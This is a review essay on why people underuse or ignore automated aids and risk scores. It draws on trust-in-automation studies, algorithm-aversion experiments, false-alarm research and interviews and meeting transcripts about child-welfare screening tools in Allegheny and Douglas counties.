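On this view, people begin with high expectations of a tool. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes an experiment in which students were about to search 200 photographs for a soldier in camouflage. The researchers promised some students advice from a computer program and others advice from a previous participant, and warned both groups that the adviser was not perfect. Before seeing the program do anything, students expected it to make about 14 errors on average, which is equivalent to being right 93 percent of the time. They expected about 46 errors from the person.

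People do not always start out so hopeful, and Dzindolet and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers found negative first expectations of automation. Muir and Moray (1996) reported in *Trust in automation. Part II* that trust in a machine rests first on faith, then on its dependability, and finally on its predictability. But when Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, faith was not the best predictor of overall trust.

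Errors shock people who expect a tool to perform well. Lee and See report that trust depends heavily on a system's worst behaviour, and that the predictability of a fault matters as much as its size. In process-control experiments, a small fault with unpredictable results reduced trust more than a large, constant error. This makes sense because an operator can correct for a thermometer that always reads five degrees high, but not for one that is sometimes wrong by two.

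People use a tool less as their trust in it falls. The operators Muir and Moray studied used automation when they trusted it and did the work by hand when they didn't. Someone who has stopped using a tool has fewer chances to see it succeed, so their low opinion can last even if the tool improves. Lee and See describe this as a loop that also works in the other direction, since people check highly trusted automation less often and may keep trusting it despite occasional faults. Two operators with slightly different first impressions can end up with one leaving everything to the automation and the other doing everything by hand.

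The loop can produce lasting disuse even if nobody overreacts. Suppose a tool is right 80 percent of the time and workers are right 70 percent of the time without it. Each worker tries the tool on five cases and stops using it if it gets two or more wrong, because its record then looks worse than her own. About 26 percent of the workers will give up a tool that would have helped them, and they won't discover their mistake because they no longer see how the tool performs. A worker whose first five cases all go well may think the tool is perfect, but she will keep using it and soon see it make mistakes.

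This account only partly fits alerts. Lee and See point out that operators can't observe an automatic pump controller while they run the pump by hand, but they can observe a system that only supplies information even when they don't rely on it. A caseworker likewise receives an alert whether or not she trusts it. But she learns whether it was right only if she checks it or later events reveal the truth, so the loop should be strongest for alerts that nobody follows up.

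### Trust in a simulated juice plant

Much of the evidence on how trust changes over time comes from experiments by John Lee and Neville Moray. According to Dzindolet and colleagues, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days. The plant had three subsystems, and participants could easily switch each one between manual and automatic control. One subsystem failed periodically in either mode. At the end of each session, participants rated their trust in the automation and their confidence in running the plant manually.

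Faults reduced trust gradually, and it recovered gradually too. According to Lee and See, trust fell and then recovered after a temporary fault. After a permanent one, it fell until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it. They report that a first-order differential equation can account for these changes. In a simple equation of that kind, T is the current level of trust, T* is the level that the tool's present performance would eventually produce, and τ is a time constant that sets how fast trust adjusts:

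dT/dt = (T* − T) / τ

The gap between T and T* shrinks by about 63 percent in each period of length τ. If a fault would eventually reduce trust from 8 to 4 on a ten-point scale, trust falls to about 5.5 after one period and 4.5 after two. Most of the drop happens early, but some of it happens well after the fault.

Under this equation, trust would return to 8 once the fault is gone. But in the experiments, trust did not recover fully when the automation became more reliable. Lee and See suggest that one reason may be that automation is hard to observe after people switch to manual control. If so, the loop occurred in these experiments, and they support the claim that distrust can persist after its cause is gone.

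Other results fit the claim less well. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), modelled how participants used the three controllers. Trust, self-confidence and individual bias together accounted for between 60.9 and 86.5 percent of the variance, so trust was only part of the explanation. Lee also found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. People who monitor a tool they distrust still have chances to see it work, which weakens the last step of the loop.

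Dzindolet and colleagues also report that people who had put a subsystem under manual or automatic control rarely switched during the session, even after failures. *Operators' reliance on automation during the control of a semi-automatic process* (Lee and Moray, 1992) examined what operators did before severe simulated accidents. When disturbances impaired manual control, very few operators switched to automatic control, even when staying with manual led to catastrophic failure. Operators did switch to manual when faults made automatic control impossible.

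This is a poor test of whether operators apply a double standard, although the behavior looks like one. Operators whose automatic controller cannot work have little choice but to switch to manual control. Those who persisted with failing manual control may have done so out of inertia rather than distrust of the automatic controller.

Lee and See report that a fault in one controller did not reduce trust in similar controllers that worked independently, which suggests that people don't always distrust a whole system because one part is faulty. In simulated aviation, however, researchers reported that distrust of one aid spread to others.

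### Why people back themselves against a better aid

Dzindolet and colleagues argue that people decide whether to use an aid by comparing how reliable they think it is with how reliable they think they are. Making an aid more accurate will therefore not increase its use unless users come to believe it is more reliable than they are. People tend to overrate their own ability, which makes them less likely to believe this. Lee and See cite an extreme case in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that was based on their own behaviour and performed exactly as well.

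Besides trust, this framework includes *automation bias*, the tendency to use a computer's answer as a shortcut instead of looking for information and weighing it. Effort also matters, and Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to rely on an aid when they are tired, bored or busy, and to do the work themselves when much depends on the result.

Studies that used photographs of camouflaged soldiers illustrate automation bias. Students saw each photograph for about three-quarters of a second. In one study, they saw a program's answer before giving their own. They erred by following the program on 27 percent of the photographs it got wrong, and by ignoring it on 13 percent of those it got right.

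In other studies, students saw the program's answer only after giving their own. At the end, they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's on ten randomly chosen trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Of the students who had learned that the program performed far better than they did, 81 percent still chose their own answers.

Distrust was only one of the reasons students gave in writing for not relying on the program. Nearly a quarter of participants in one experiment said they trusted the program less than themselves. Among students who had learned that the program made about as many errors as they did, 71 percent said they would not earn more by relying on it, which was a sensible conclusion. Others, including one who wrote "It seems more 'fair' to me," felt that they should be paid for their own work.

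Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish three kinds of error. People make a *recognition error* when they don't realise they can choose between automation and manual control, an *appraisal error* when they misjudge which is better, and an *action error* when they knowingly choose the worse option. A student who wants to earn her own coupons may be making an action error, and better information about the program's accuracy would not change her mind. A caseworker may also want to rely on her own judgment, and she has more reason to because she has to answer for her decisions.

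*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) reports three further studies that looked more closely at the effect of errors. Students at Cameron University again searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with an automated aid. At first they considered the aid trustworthy and reliable. After they saw it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. Students given this explanation trusted and relied on the aid more, even when it didn't deserve their trust.

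The explanation in these studies covered the aid's general weaknesses, not the reason for a particular answer. In the earlier studies, the researchers told students that the program looked for contrasts that suggested a human being. Someone who knows this can see how a shadow might cause an error, and need not conclude that the program is broken. An explanation may therefore help by making an otherwise baffling error predictable, which would fit the finding that unpredictable faults damage trust most.

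This is direct evidence that a missing explanation can contribute to disuse, even of a good tool. But the explanation also raised trust where trust was unwarranted, so it seems to have made students more forgiving without making them better judges of the aid. A supplier can exploit this by blaming a tool's failures on bad data. That explanation may be honest and may reassure staff, but the tool will be no more accurate while the data stay bad.

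### Algorithm aversion

The best-known version of the argument is in *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which uses "algorithm" to mean any evidence-based formula or rule for forecasting. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 136 studies on predicting human health and behaviour, in which algorithms outperformed people by 10 percent on average.

In the first of their five studies, 361 participants played admissions officers at a business school. From eight facts about each applicant, such as test scores and work experience, they predicted how well the applicant had done compared with classmates. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups. One group saw a statistical model's predictions for 15 applicants alongside the true results. Another made its own predictions and saw how accurate they were, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then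 chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for the next ten applicants. They earned a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result. The choice applied to all ten applicants, so nobody could use the model for some and overrule it for others.

The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five studies. Yet participants who had seen it perform were less confident in it and less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The effect persisted in one study where the human alternative was another, anonymous participant, so pride in one's own judgement can't be the whole explanation. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence more quickly in an algorithm than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake. They compare this to a driver who forgives her own bad choice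 of route but stops trusting a satnav that makes the same one.

This is stronger evidence of overreaction than the juice plant case, because participants in the relevant groups saw the model's results, including its successes, whether or not they relied on it.

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016). They told 288 participants that a model for predicting school students' maths results was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between using the model's 20 forecasts unchanged and not using them at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles if they chose the model, and a third could overrule it on 10 of the students. A fourth group saw all the forecasts and could use them as much or as little as they liked.

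Across three studies, people were considerably more likely to choose an imperfect model when they could modify its forecasts, and they made better forecasts as a result. The size of the changes allowed made surprisingly little difference. People who could make changes were also more satisfied with the process and more likely to believe the model was better than they were. Dietvorst and colleagues infer that people want some control over the outcome, but not necessarily much. Tightly limiting changes also keeps people from doing much harm to a good forecast.

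Some apparent algorithm aversion may be a general reluctance to accept advice. In a supplementary study, the same researchers found that people also preferred to use another participant's forecasts when they could modify them. In *Attitudinal predictors of relative reliance on human vs. automated advisors*, Merritt, Sinha and colleagues gave participants advice on X-ray screening from an automated aid and from what the participants believed was another human, and found high disuse of both.

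Letting people adjust a tool's output may also do little for professionals who can already override its alerts, since lack of control over the final decision is unlikely to be why they ignore them. It is more promising where an agency requires staff to adopt a score unchanged.

### Why other experiments find that people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that people often prefer advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. This conflicts less than it seems to with the 2015 paper on algorithm aversion. Logg and colleagues point out that the 2015 paper was about the effect of seeing an algorithm err, although other writers have cited it as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general. In the 2015 experiments, most participants who had no information about the model's performance chose to use it, so the findings of the two papers are largely consistent for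 people who have not yet seen the tool fail.

Whether people use an algorithm also depends on the alternative, since a person can prefer an algorithm to a stranger and still prefer her own judgment to both. The students who looked for camouflaged soldiers expected far fewer errors from a program than from another person, yet most of them relied on their own judgment when money was at stake. We therefore cannot infer from experiments that compare two advisers whether a professional will give up her own opinion for either of them.

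Experiments also differ in the form and timing of the choice. Dietvorst's participants often had to take all of the model's forecasts or none, whereas someone who receives advice may be free to move part of the way towards it. In the soldier studies, people followed the program too readily when they saw its answer first, but refused to let their pay depend on its results when they had answered first themselves. An alert can also arrive before or after a professional has formed a judgment. For example, a caseworker may open a file because of an alert, or she may receive the alert after she has already visited the family.

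### From students to professionals

Most of this evidence comes from students and online participants. In the 2015 experiments, the laboratory samples had average ages of 21 to 24, and the online samples 33 to 34. None of the participants had to face an applicant they had rejected. The stakes were also small. Under the payment rule in the first 2016 study, a set of forecasts with an average error of 17.5 percentiles would have earned $2.

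Experience with automation may make professionals more tolerant than students. Lee and See describe a comparison in which students were more self-confident than pilots and less inclined to hand tasks to automation. The researcher attributed the difference to the pilots' greater familiarity with automation.

Experience with the task itself may have the opposite effect. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which expertise in the subject reduced people's reliance on algorithmic forecasts and led to worse performance. Lee and See report that errors by a navigation aid reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a city they knew than in one they didn't. These results suggest that a veteran caseworker who knows a lot about families but little about a new risk score would be quick to drop it after an error, though neither experiment tested anyone in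 that position.

Surveys confirm that many professionals don't use algorithms. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a survey of 183 clinical psychologists, in which only 31 percent used algorithms for clinical predictions, and another of 149 professional forecasters, many of whom ignored algorithms or gave them too little weight. But these figures don't show that the professionals had stopped using an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. Some may never have had a suitable one. Dzindolet and colleagues mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers said they turned off their automated systems. The researchers link this to the high stakes of combat, but frequent false alarms could also have led soldiers to turn the systems off.

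Dietvorst's participants received the same data as the model, and the researchers knew that the model was better. Professionals often have to judge for themselves whether a tool is better than they are. When a professional drops a tool after an error, the tool may not be better than she is, and the error may be a sign of that. Her decision counts as algorithm aversion only if someone has compared her performance with the tool's.

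### Whether lost trust can be repaired

The juice-plant experiments found that a run of correct outputs can restore some of the lost trust, but recovery takes time and may not be complete. It is harder after a poor start. Lee and See report that people's trust and reliance remained lower when automation started out unreliable and then improved, while trust held up better when it started well and then declined. An agency that launches a poor tool and plans to improve it later may therefore face lower trust and reliance long after the launch.

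Staff also need to see the correct outputs. Dzindolet and colleagues found that students were less inclined to underuse a superior program when they received feedback on its performance, either after each trial or at the end. The 81 percent who turned down a far better program show that feedback doesn't persuade everyone. An agency could try telling staff what happened after they ignored an alert, including when they were right to ignore it.

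Retraining is more promising if it teaches staff where a tool fails than if it offers general reassurance. Operators in the process-control studies learned to accommodate a permanent fault once they understood it, and Lee and See cite evidence that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault in advance. Staff who know where a risk score is weak can discount it there and still use it elsewhere.

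Reassurance can still work even when it is false. Lee and See describe an experiment by Bliss, Dunn and Fuller (1995) in which false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings, but gossip that understated how often false alarms occurred counteracted the effect. People who regain their trust this way are relying on a false belief, which further errors may well expose.

Between people, an apology can express regret and an intention to do better. Software has no intentions, although Lee and See argue that it embodies those of its designers, so an apology would have to come from the supplier or the agency. It might restore some belief in their good faith, but staff would still need evidence that the tool had improved. The corrected wording that Eckerd Connects reported in Illinois dealt only with what the score meant, so it gave caseworkers no better reason to believe that the score identified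 the right children.

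## The view that alerts are ignored because users cannot see what they rest on

The corrected wording also left Illinois caseworkers unable to see which facts about a family had produced its score. On another view of why professionals disregard tools, this opacity is the main trouble, and staff would ignore an opaque score or alert even if it were usually right. The argument has four steps:

1. A professional must be able to justify her decisions to other people, such as a supervisor, a judge or the family concerned.
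2. She cannot check a tool's output unless she can see what it rests on.
3. She cannot combine the output with what she already knows either, because it may rest on the same facts, and she would then count them twice.
4. She cannot justify relying on output that she can neither check nor combine with her own knowledge, so she sets it aside.

If the argument is sound, making a tool more accurate will do little for its use until staff can see behind the output.

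### Counting the same fact twice

The third step is the least obvious, but a small calculation shows why it matters. Suppose a worker on a child-protection hotline thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a child is in danger, partly because neighbours have reported the family four times. Her odds are one to four. A tool then gives the child a high score, and high scores are four times as common among children in danger as among other children. How far should she change her mind? The rule is:

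new odds = old odds × how many times likelier the score is if the child is in danger, *given everything she already knows*

If the score comes from separate evidence that she has not seen, she should multiply her odds by four, which raises the chance of danger from 20 to 50 percent. If the score is high only because of the same four reports, it adds nothing, and she should stay at 20 percent. When she doesn't know the inputs, she can't tell which case is closer to the truth.

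The problem is real, but she should ignore the score only if it merely repeats what she knows. If she thinks it might contain something new, she should normally move her own estimate part of the way towards it. She could also manage without seeing the inputs if she had a good record of what happened to earlier children who had worried her about as much and had also received high scores. That record would give her the number she needs, but a worker who never hears how her cases turned out doesn't have one.

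The fourth step is weaker still, because people can justify relying on things they cannot check. Manzey and colleagues mention remote smoke detectors and in-flight icing alerts as warnings that recipients cannot check against other data. They also note that airline crews normally have to respond to every alert from their collision-avoidance system. A pilot can justify obeying such an alert by citing the rule, without knowing why the alert went off.

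### Alarms that students could and could not check

Manzey and colleagues tested the argument more directly in their own experiments, in which a total of 256 students ran a simulated chemical plant. The students solved subtraction problems to order chemicals while inspecting containers of the finished product with the help of an alarm system. A red light meant the system had classed a container as faulty, and a green light meant it had not. The student then sent the container for reworking or let it pass.

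In every group, the system caught 80 percent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 percent of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were faulty, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of a group's alarms were true. Everyone practised on 100 containers with feedback and then saw the system's actual record, so the students knew how accurate their alarms were. The experiments differed in whether students could check the information behind an alarm, and in what they had to give up to do so.

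In the first experiment, 56 students had no way to check whether an alarm was true. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered them all. But of the 21 whose alarms were true 70 or 90 percent of the time, 16 answered nearly every one, even though they couldn't see what the alarms rested on either. This is strong evidence against the idea that opacity alone makes people ignore warnings.

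Ignoring the less reliable alarms was also sensible. A correct decision earned two points and a wrong one lost two, so when most alarms were false, a student who could not tell which were true did best by ignoring them all. Manzey and colleagues add that this holds only if a missed fault is not dramatically worse than a false alarm.

In the second experiment, 80 students did the same work with an extra button that opened an image of the heat inside the container. The image always showed whether the alarm was right. Each check took about eight seconds, during which students could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when nine in ten alarms were false, students checked most of them. Of the 32 students whose alarms were true 10 or 30 percent of the time, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second round.

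The students seem to have checked more alarms than was good for their pay. In the first experiment, those with the less reliable alarms filled about 75 orders in a 13-minute round, at 1.5 points each, so they could have earned a little over one point in the eight seconds a check took. When one alarm in ten was true, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it saved four points one time in ten, or 0.4 points on average. Manzey and colleagues had expected students to check most when half the alarms were true, because an alarm then leaves the most doubt. Instead, many students accepted a 10 percent risk of reworking a good container but not a 10 percent risk of passing a faulty one, although both mistakes carried the same penalty.

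Students made the right decision more often when most alarms were false. They decided correctly after 98 percent of alarms when only a tenth were true, but after 87 percent when nine-tenths were true, because they checked fewer alarms when they had good reason to believe them.

The third experiment made students inspect two readings instead of one, which lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. The 60 students checked somewhat less often, but the pattern across groups hardly changed, and only three students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. In the fourth experiment, another 60 students had to exchange the plant's coolant as well as do their other tasks. This time, students ignored most alarms when 10 percent were true, and responded to most without checking when 70 percent were true.

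| Share of alarms that were true | No check possible | Check takes about 8 seconds | Check takes about 14 seconds | Check possible, but an extra task to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Mostly ignored | Mostly checked | Checking most common | Mostly ignored |
| 30% | Many ignored | Mostly checked | Checking most common | Checking most common |
| 50% | Many ignored | Checking most common | Checking most common | Checking most common |
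| 70% | Mostly answered | Checking most common | Checking most common | Mostly answered unchecked |
| 90% | Mostly answered | Answering unchecked most common | Checking much less common | Answering unchecked most common |

Students left large numbers of alarms unanswered only when at least half of the alarms were false and the students either could not check them or had too much else to do. False alarms alone do not explain the results, because the share of false alarms in each row of the table was the same in every experiment, yet students ignored many alarms in some experiments and very few in others. Being unable to check alarms does not explain the results alone either, because students who could not check at all still answered alarms that were usually true.

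Most of this is consistent with the view that people ignore alerts because so many are false. In the first experiment, students could respond only by treating the alarm as true, which is wasteful when most alarms are false. The button gave them a less wasteful way to deal with false alarms, so they dealt with more of them. This explanation is correct, but it doesn't explain why they kept checking even when it left them worse off.

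The comparison calls for caution because each experiment used different students, and the maximum bonus was €8 in the first and €15 in the others. The button also revealed the container's true state every time, within seconds, and going from eight seconds to 14 is a poor guide to what happens when a check means a home visit. The button did not show how the system had reached its result, so the experiments support giving people evidence about the case rather than the tool's reasons.

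### Warnings that drivers could understand

People can understand a warning without a button or a stated reason if they can see what caused it. Lees and Lee designed their driving study around this possibility. They put 64 drivers, aged 20 to 35, in a simulator for about 27 minutes. Each driver met five hazards that required braking or steering and 12 milder events that did not, such as a parking car straightening its position.

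The drivers were in four groups of 16. One group had no warning system, and one had a system that sounded only for the five hazards. In the group with *unnecessary* warnings, the system also sounded for the 12 milder events, so drivers could see what had set it off. In the group with *false* warnings, the 12 extra warnings sounded about 100 metres before or after those events, so they seemed to drivers to have no cause. In these last two groups, only five of the 17 warnings (29 percent) signalled a hazard that required action.

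On a five-point scale, average trust was 2.5 among drivers who had received false warnings and 3.8 among those who had received unnecessary ones. Trust in the second group was at least as high as among drivers whose warnings were all accurate, who averaged 3.3. When one of the slower hazards developed, drivers used to unnecessary warnings braked more often than any other group. Drivers used to false warnings braked less and swerved more, much like drivers who had no warning system.

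The positive predictive value was identical, so it can't explain the difference. The result also fits Dzindolet and colleagues' finding that students kept more trust in an aid when they knew why it might err.

But the two kinds of warning differed in more than how easy they were to understand. An unnecessary warning drew attention to something that could have become dangerous, so some drivers may have found it helpful as well as comprehensible. Drivers braked after 82 percent of the unnecessary warnings, compared with 35 percent of the false ones. The groups were also small, and they did not differ detectably when a parked car suddenly pulled out at the end of the drive. Lees and Lee caution that unnecessary warnings may become annoying over a longer period.

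The study also didn't test the case that matters most to the argument from opacity, a correct warning that the driver doesn't understand. Lees and Lee classify an alarm as "incomprehensible" if it signals a real hazard but seems inconsistent to the driver. They suggest that drivers may ignore such an alarm, depending on how much they trust the system. But their experiment compared only warnings that nobody needed.

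### Guessing at the Allegheny score

A child-protection tool could plausibly give correct output that baffles its users. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in 2016 for its child-protection hotline staff. When somebody reports a concern about a child, a call screener gathers information and runs the tool, which uses hundreds of items in public records to score the risk, from 1 to 20, that the child will be removed from home within two years. The screener recommends whether the county should investigate, and a supervisor decides.

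At the time of this research, a score of 18 or more required an investigation unless the supervisor overrode it and gave written reasons. Those scores worked as alerts. Staff could weigh lower scores as they saw fit.

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors and watched most of them at work. They found that most knew very little about how the tool worked or what data it used, although many had used it for years. Staff remembered some basic training in how to run it. The screen showed them a number or a message about mandatory screening, without giving reasons.

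The county published technical documents about the tool online, but the people who designed and ran it told staff little about it because they feared that staff would manipulate the inputs to get the score they wanted. One worker compared using the score to having religious faith.

So the staff investigated the scores themselves. Call screeners bet informally on what a score would be, and colleagues discussed scores that surprised them. Some ran the tool twice, once with a particular relative included and once without, to see how much the score changed.

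They learned this way that repeated reports about a family raised the score, and that younger children tended to receive higher scores than teenagers. They were also broadly right that adding people to a report raised the score, although the number of children had a small negative weight. One screener said that the current allegations had no effect, but the tool had used their general type since 2018. A supervisor thought that a family's use of public assistance raised the score, but the tool had stopped using welfare records in November 2018.

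These mistakes matter because staff used their guesses to correct the score. They often overrode a high score when they thought it came from repeated reports that meant little, such as separated parents repeatedly reporting each other. This is the double-counting problem in practice, and a worker who has guessed the inputs correctly may handle it well. But a worker who discounts a high score because the family has many children would be correcting in the wrong direction, because the tool has already lowered the score for that reason.

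Opacity can also make a tool look less accurate than it is. A worker who can't see why a score is high, and won't learn the outcome for years, is likely to judge the score by whether she agrees with it, so a correct score that surprises her looks like an error. Kawakami and colleagues report that unexplained surprises led some staff to regard the tool as oversensitive or unreliable. One supervisor had seen a score change from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the inputs, and had no way to find out whether this was a fault.

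The best evidence that staff ignored scores because they were opaque comes from mid-range scores, about 10 to 14. Workers generally disregarded these scores, and some wanted to know what lay behind them. But a score of 12 is also less informative than a score of 3 or 19, with or without an explanation. High scores came with no more explanation than mid-range ones, yet staff paid attention to them, partly because the county's rules required it. One screener said they would pay more attention to the score if they knew more about how the tool reached it. This is direct testimony for the argument, though the screener was predicting their own behaviour.

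Such predictions can be wrong. Another screener told the researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person see a high score and switch from recommending no investigation to recommending one. The screener explained, "I have to recommend it," although the score was below the mandatory level.

The staff in that episode did feel a need to justify their decisions, as the first step of the argument claims. Supervisors found it hard to explain to caseworkers why they had sent them a family to investigate, since the caseworkers never saw the score, and some staff wanted the tool to help them justify such decisions. But supervisors had to write an explanation when they overrode a mandatory score, and not when they followed it. Some staff also sometimes agreed with the score against their own judgement because managers monitored how often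 they overrode it. When an agency demands reasons only for disagreeing with a tool, the need to justify decisions can lead people to follow a score they can't explain.

### Inputs, weights and the case itself

In *Why Do I Care What's Similar?*, Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022) asked 12 of the same call screeners and supervisors about ten possible changes to the county's tool, seven of them illustrated with sketches. Their answers suggest that workers who ask what a score rests on may want to see its inputs, the weight of each input, or the facts of the case behind those inputs.

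Suppose a family scores 16: 3 points that every family receives, 8 for past reports and 5 for a parent's criminal record. A worker who knows only the inputs knows that past reports count, so she may already have considered some of what the score reflects. If she also knows the weights, she can see that past reports supplied half the score. She has to open the reports to discover that they all concern the same incident, and she might then decide that those 8 points mean little.

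Some users wanted to know what data the tool used. One screener would have welcomed even a general idea of the sources. The same worker remembered a child with serious behavioural problems who had received a low score, and thought this was because the child's treatment records were held in another county. Anyone who knows that the tool doesn't have access to such records has a reason not to be reassured by the low score.

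Other requests were about how much each input counted. A supervisor wanted to know how much public assistance counted against a family, compared with having a parent who earned over $100,000. A list of inputs would have partly answered that question by showing that the tool no longer used welfare records.

But the seven workers who saw a sketch listing factors they might have overlooked wanted more than weights. Six thought the sketch at least somewhat helpful, and all seven said its value would depend on how much detail it gave. One listed factor was that this was the mother's fourth referral. A screener immediately asked what was in the report, since the four referrals might be about one incident or come from people who were sick of her.

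All eight workers who considered it liked the idea of adding or removing facts and seeing the score change. It would be a better version of the experiments they already did by hand. The county's fear of manipulation applies most strongly to this feature, but secrecy had not removed the temptation. One worker who believed that allegations affected the score was wary of entering too many, in case they raised it unfairly. Workers suggested that supervisors should see both the original and the adjusted score, and that anyone who changed it should have to explain why, which would at least make the adjustments visible.

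Workers were less receptive to some kinds of explanation. Six of nine thought it would be useful to see what had happened in similar past cases, but others doubted that families could be compared. One supervisor said, "Why do I care what's similar? It's not this case." When the researchers showed a curve representing the tool's uncertainty, some workers expected to read only its peak.

These findings are all based on people's reactions to sketches. Nobody used the new designs to decide a real case, so the interviews show what information staff felt they lacked, but not whether having it would improve their decisions.

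The proposed changes also would not let a call screener check a prediction the way the button in the chemical plant let students check whether a container was faulty. Students could find out because the container was already faulty or sound. No record can show a screener whether a child will be removed from home in the next two years. She can check that the facts behind a score are correct and relevant, but the prediction stays uncertain however much of the tool she can see.

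Some workers also objected to what the tool predicted. They wanted to know whether a child was safe now or would be in the coming weeks, and all five who discussed this in the design interviews agreed that the tool was predicting a different kind of risk. One screener said that the risk of removal had very little to do with immediate safety. A worker who takes that view may understand why a score is high and still disregard it.

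## The view that frontline workers know what the tool does not

A call screener who disregards a risk score because it predicts the wrong thing is exercising professional judgement. Perhaps most disregard of risk scores is also professional judgement, by workers who have information about the family that the tool lacks and who better understand what they have to decide. If so, fewer false alerts and fuller explanations would change little, since the tool would still lack that information.

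### Discretion at the front line

This position owes much to Michael Lipsky, who wrote about "street-level bureaucrats" such as social workers, police officers and teachers. Saxena and Guha (2023) explain in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that these workers deal closely with the public and make decisions about people by interpreting policy in the situation at hand. A rule may tell a caseworker to investigate neglect, for example, but she has to decide whether a flat that is cold because the boiler broke that week counts as neglect. Saxena and Guha, who spent two years studying a child-welfare agency, describe how workers use discretion to fill gaps in the data and settle conflicts between sources. They also cite Alkhatib and Bernstein's argument that an official can think afresh about a case unlike any she has met, whereas an algorithm has to learn from new data before it can handle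 such a case better.

For a risk score, the argument has four parts. The score comes from old records, which the worker has usually read already. It leaves out the report that has just come in. It predicts something like removal from home within two years, but the worker has to decide whether somebody should visit this family now. She also has to answer for that decision. The official position in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, allows for these concerns. The county DHS's *Predictive Risk Algorithms* (2024) states that screeners always keep the discretion to treat the score as one part of a "holistic consideration of risk".

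The point about old records is the weakest, because a model can weigh familiar facts better than people do, as it did in Dietvorst's experiments. The missing report is more serious because better weighting cannot recover information the tool never received.

A screener can believe a score and still override it, because the score predicts whether a child will be removed from home, not whether an investigation is needed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, note that the need for an investigation also depends on resources, recent investigations and what the caller said. Suppose a score correctly puts a child at high risk of removal, but a social worker already visits the family every week. A new investigation might add nothing, so the screener closes the report, and neither she nor the tool has made a mistake. Measures of appropriate reliance that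 classify every recommendation as right or wrong cannot account for this case.

### Forty-one meetings in Douglas County

Researchers usually have to infer how workers use a score from their decisions, or ask them about it afterwards. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses better evidence, transcripts of the meetings where caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, decided what to do about reports of maltreatment.

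The county had recently introduced a tool that uses 460 predictors to score a child's risk of removal from home within 24 months, on a scale from 1 to 20. Children who scored below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal, and those who scored 20 had a 35 percent chance. In a randomised trial, the county showed the score to only some teams. It videotaped 52 meetings, and the 41 surviving recordings cover 207 referrals, only some of which went to teams that could see the score.

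The teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral. They read the family's history, then the new report, and then discussed the case. Teams with access to the score opened it only after this first discussion, with instructions to factor it into their final decision. This order keeps the score from influencing the team's first impression, but it also means the team already has a view to defend when it sees the score.

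When the score agreed with a team's own assessment, the team said so and moved on. One caseworker said that if the score supports your decision, "you're good". Eiermann and colleagues did not see anyone question a score in these cases.

Scores in the middle of the range annoyed people. A team that could not decide about a complicated referral looked up the score, found an 8, and learned nothing from it. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number for me", and another called such scores useless. The screen also showed the predicted removal rate at each score, so a team could have chosen a rate above which it would investigate. The teams discussed only the score, but ignoring the rates may have mattered little because they differed only moderately in the middle of the scale.

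Teams talked longest when they disagreed with the score, and they mostly discussed what was wrong with it. Caseworkers complained that it gave too much weight to the past and to particular risks such as alcohol, and that it lacked context. One team closed a referral with a score of 19 because the concerns about drug or alcohol use were old and the agency had already investigated them. Another thought a score was too high because it reflected allegations against a biological parent, with whom the child did not stay overnight, when the new report concerned a step-parent. In four cases, caseworkers defended closing a referral by saying that the family already had a social worker or that the parents had a referral to a substance-abuse counsellor.

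Eiermann and colleagues found only two decisions that changed because of a score. In one, a team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial details. After seeing the score of 16, a caseworker pointed out that nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, a team had meant to close a report of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. The score was 20, and a caseworker said, "I don't feel comfortable". The team then messaged the colleagues handling the open referral and proposed a single investigation. Both teams moved towards investigating, which fits the wider trial's finding that access to scores made staff slightly more likely to investigate high-risk cases.

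The researchers also tested whether scores predicted decisions across the referrals and found no significant association (a coefficient of −0.02 per point, p = 0.72). They took this as confirmation that scores rarely changed anybody's mind, but it is weak confirmation because the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, a referral scoring ten points higher than another could have had odds of investigation anywhere from about 60 percent lower to 80 percent higher.

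The result is also odd even if the teams ignored the score, because if the teams and the tool were both identifying children in danger, their conclusions should have agreed to some extent. There was some agreement in Allegheny County, where De-Arteaga and colleagues applied the county's tool to referrals that arrived before it existed. Staff had investigated 58 percent of the referrals the tool would have marked for mandatory investigation, compared with about 45 percent of referrals overall. The regression cannot show whether the Douglas County teams were judging something very different from the risk of removal, or whether the teams' or the tool's assessments were poor.

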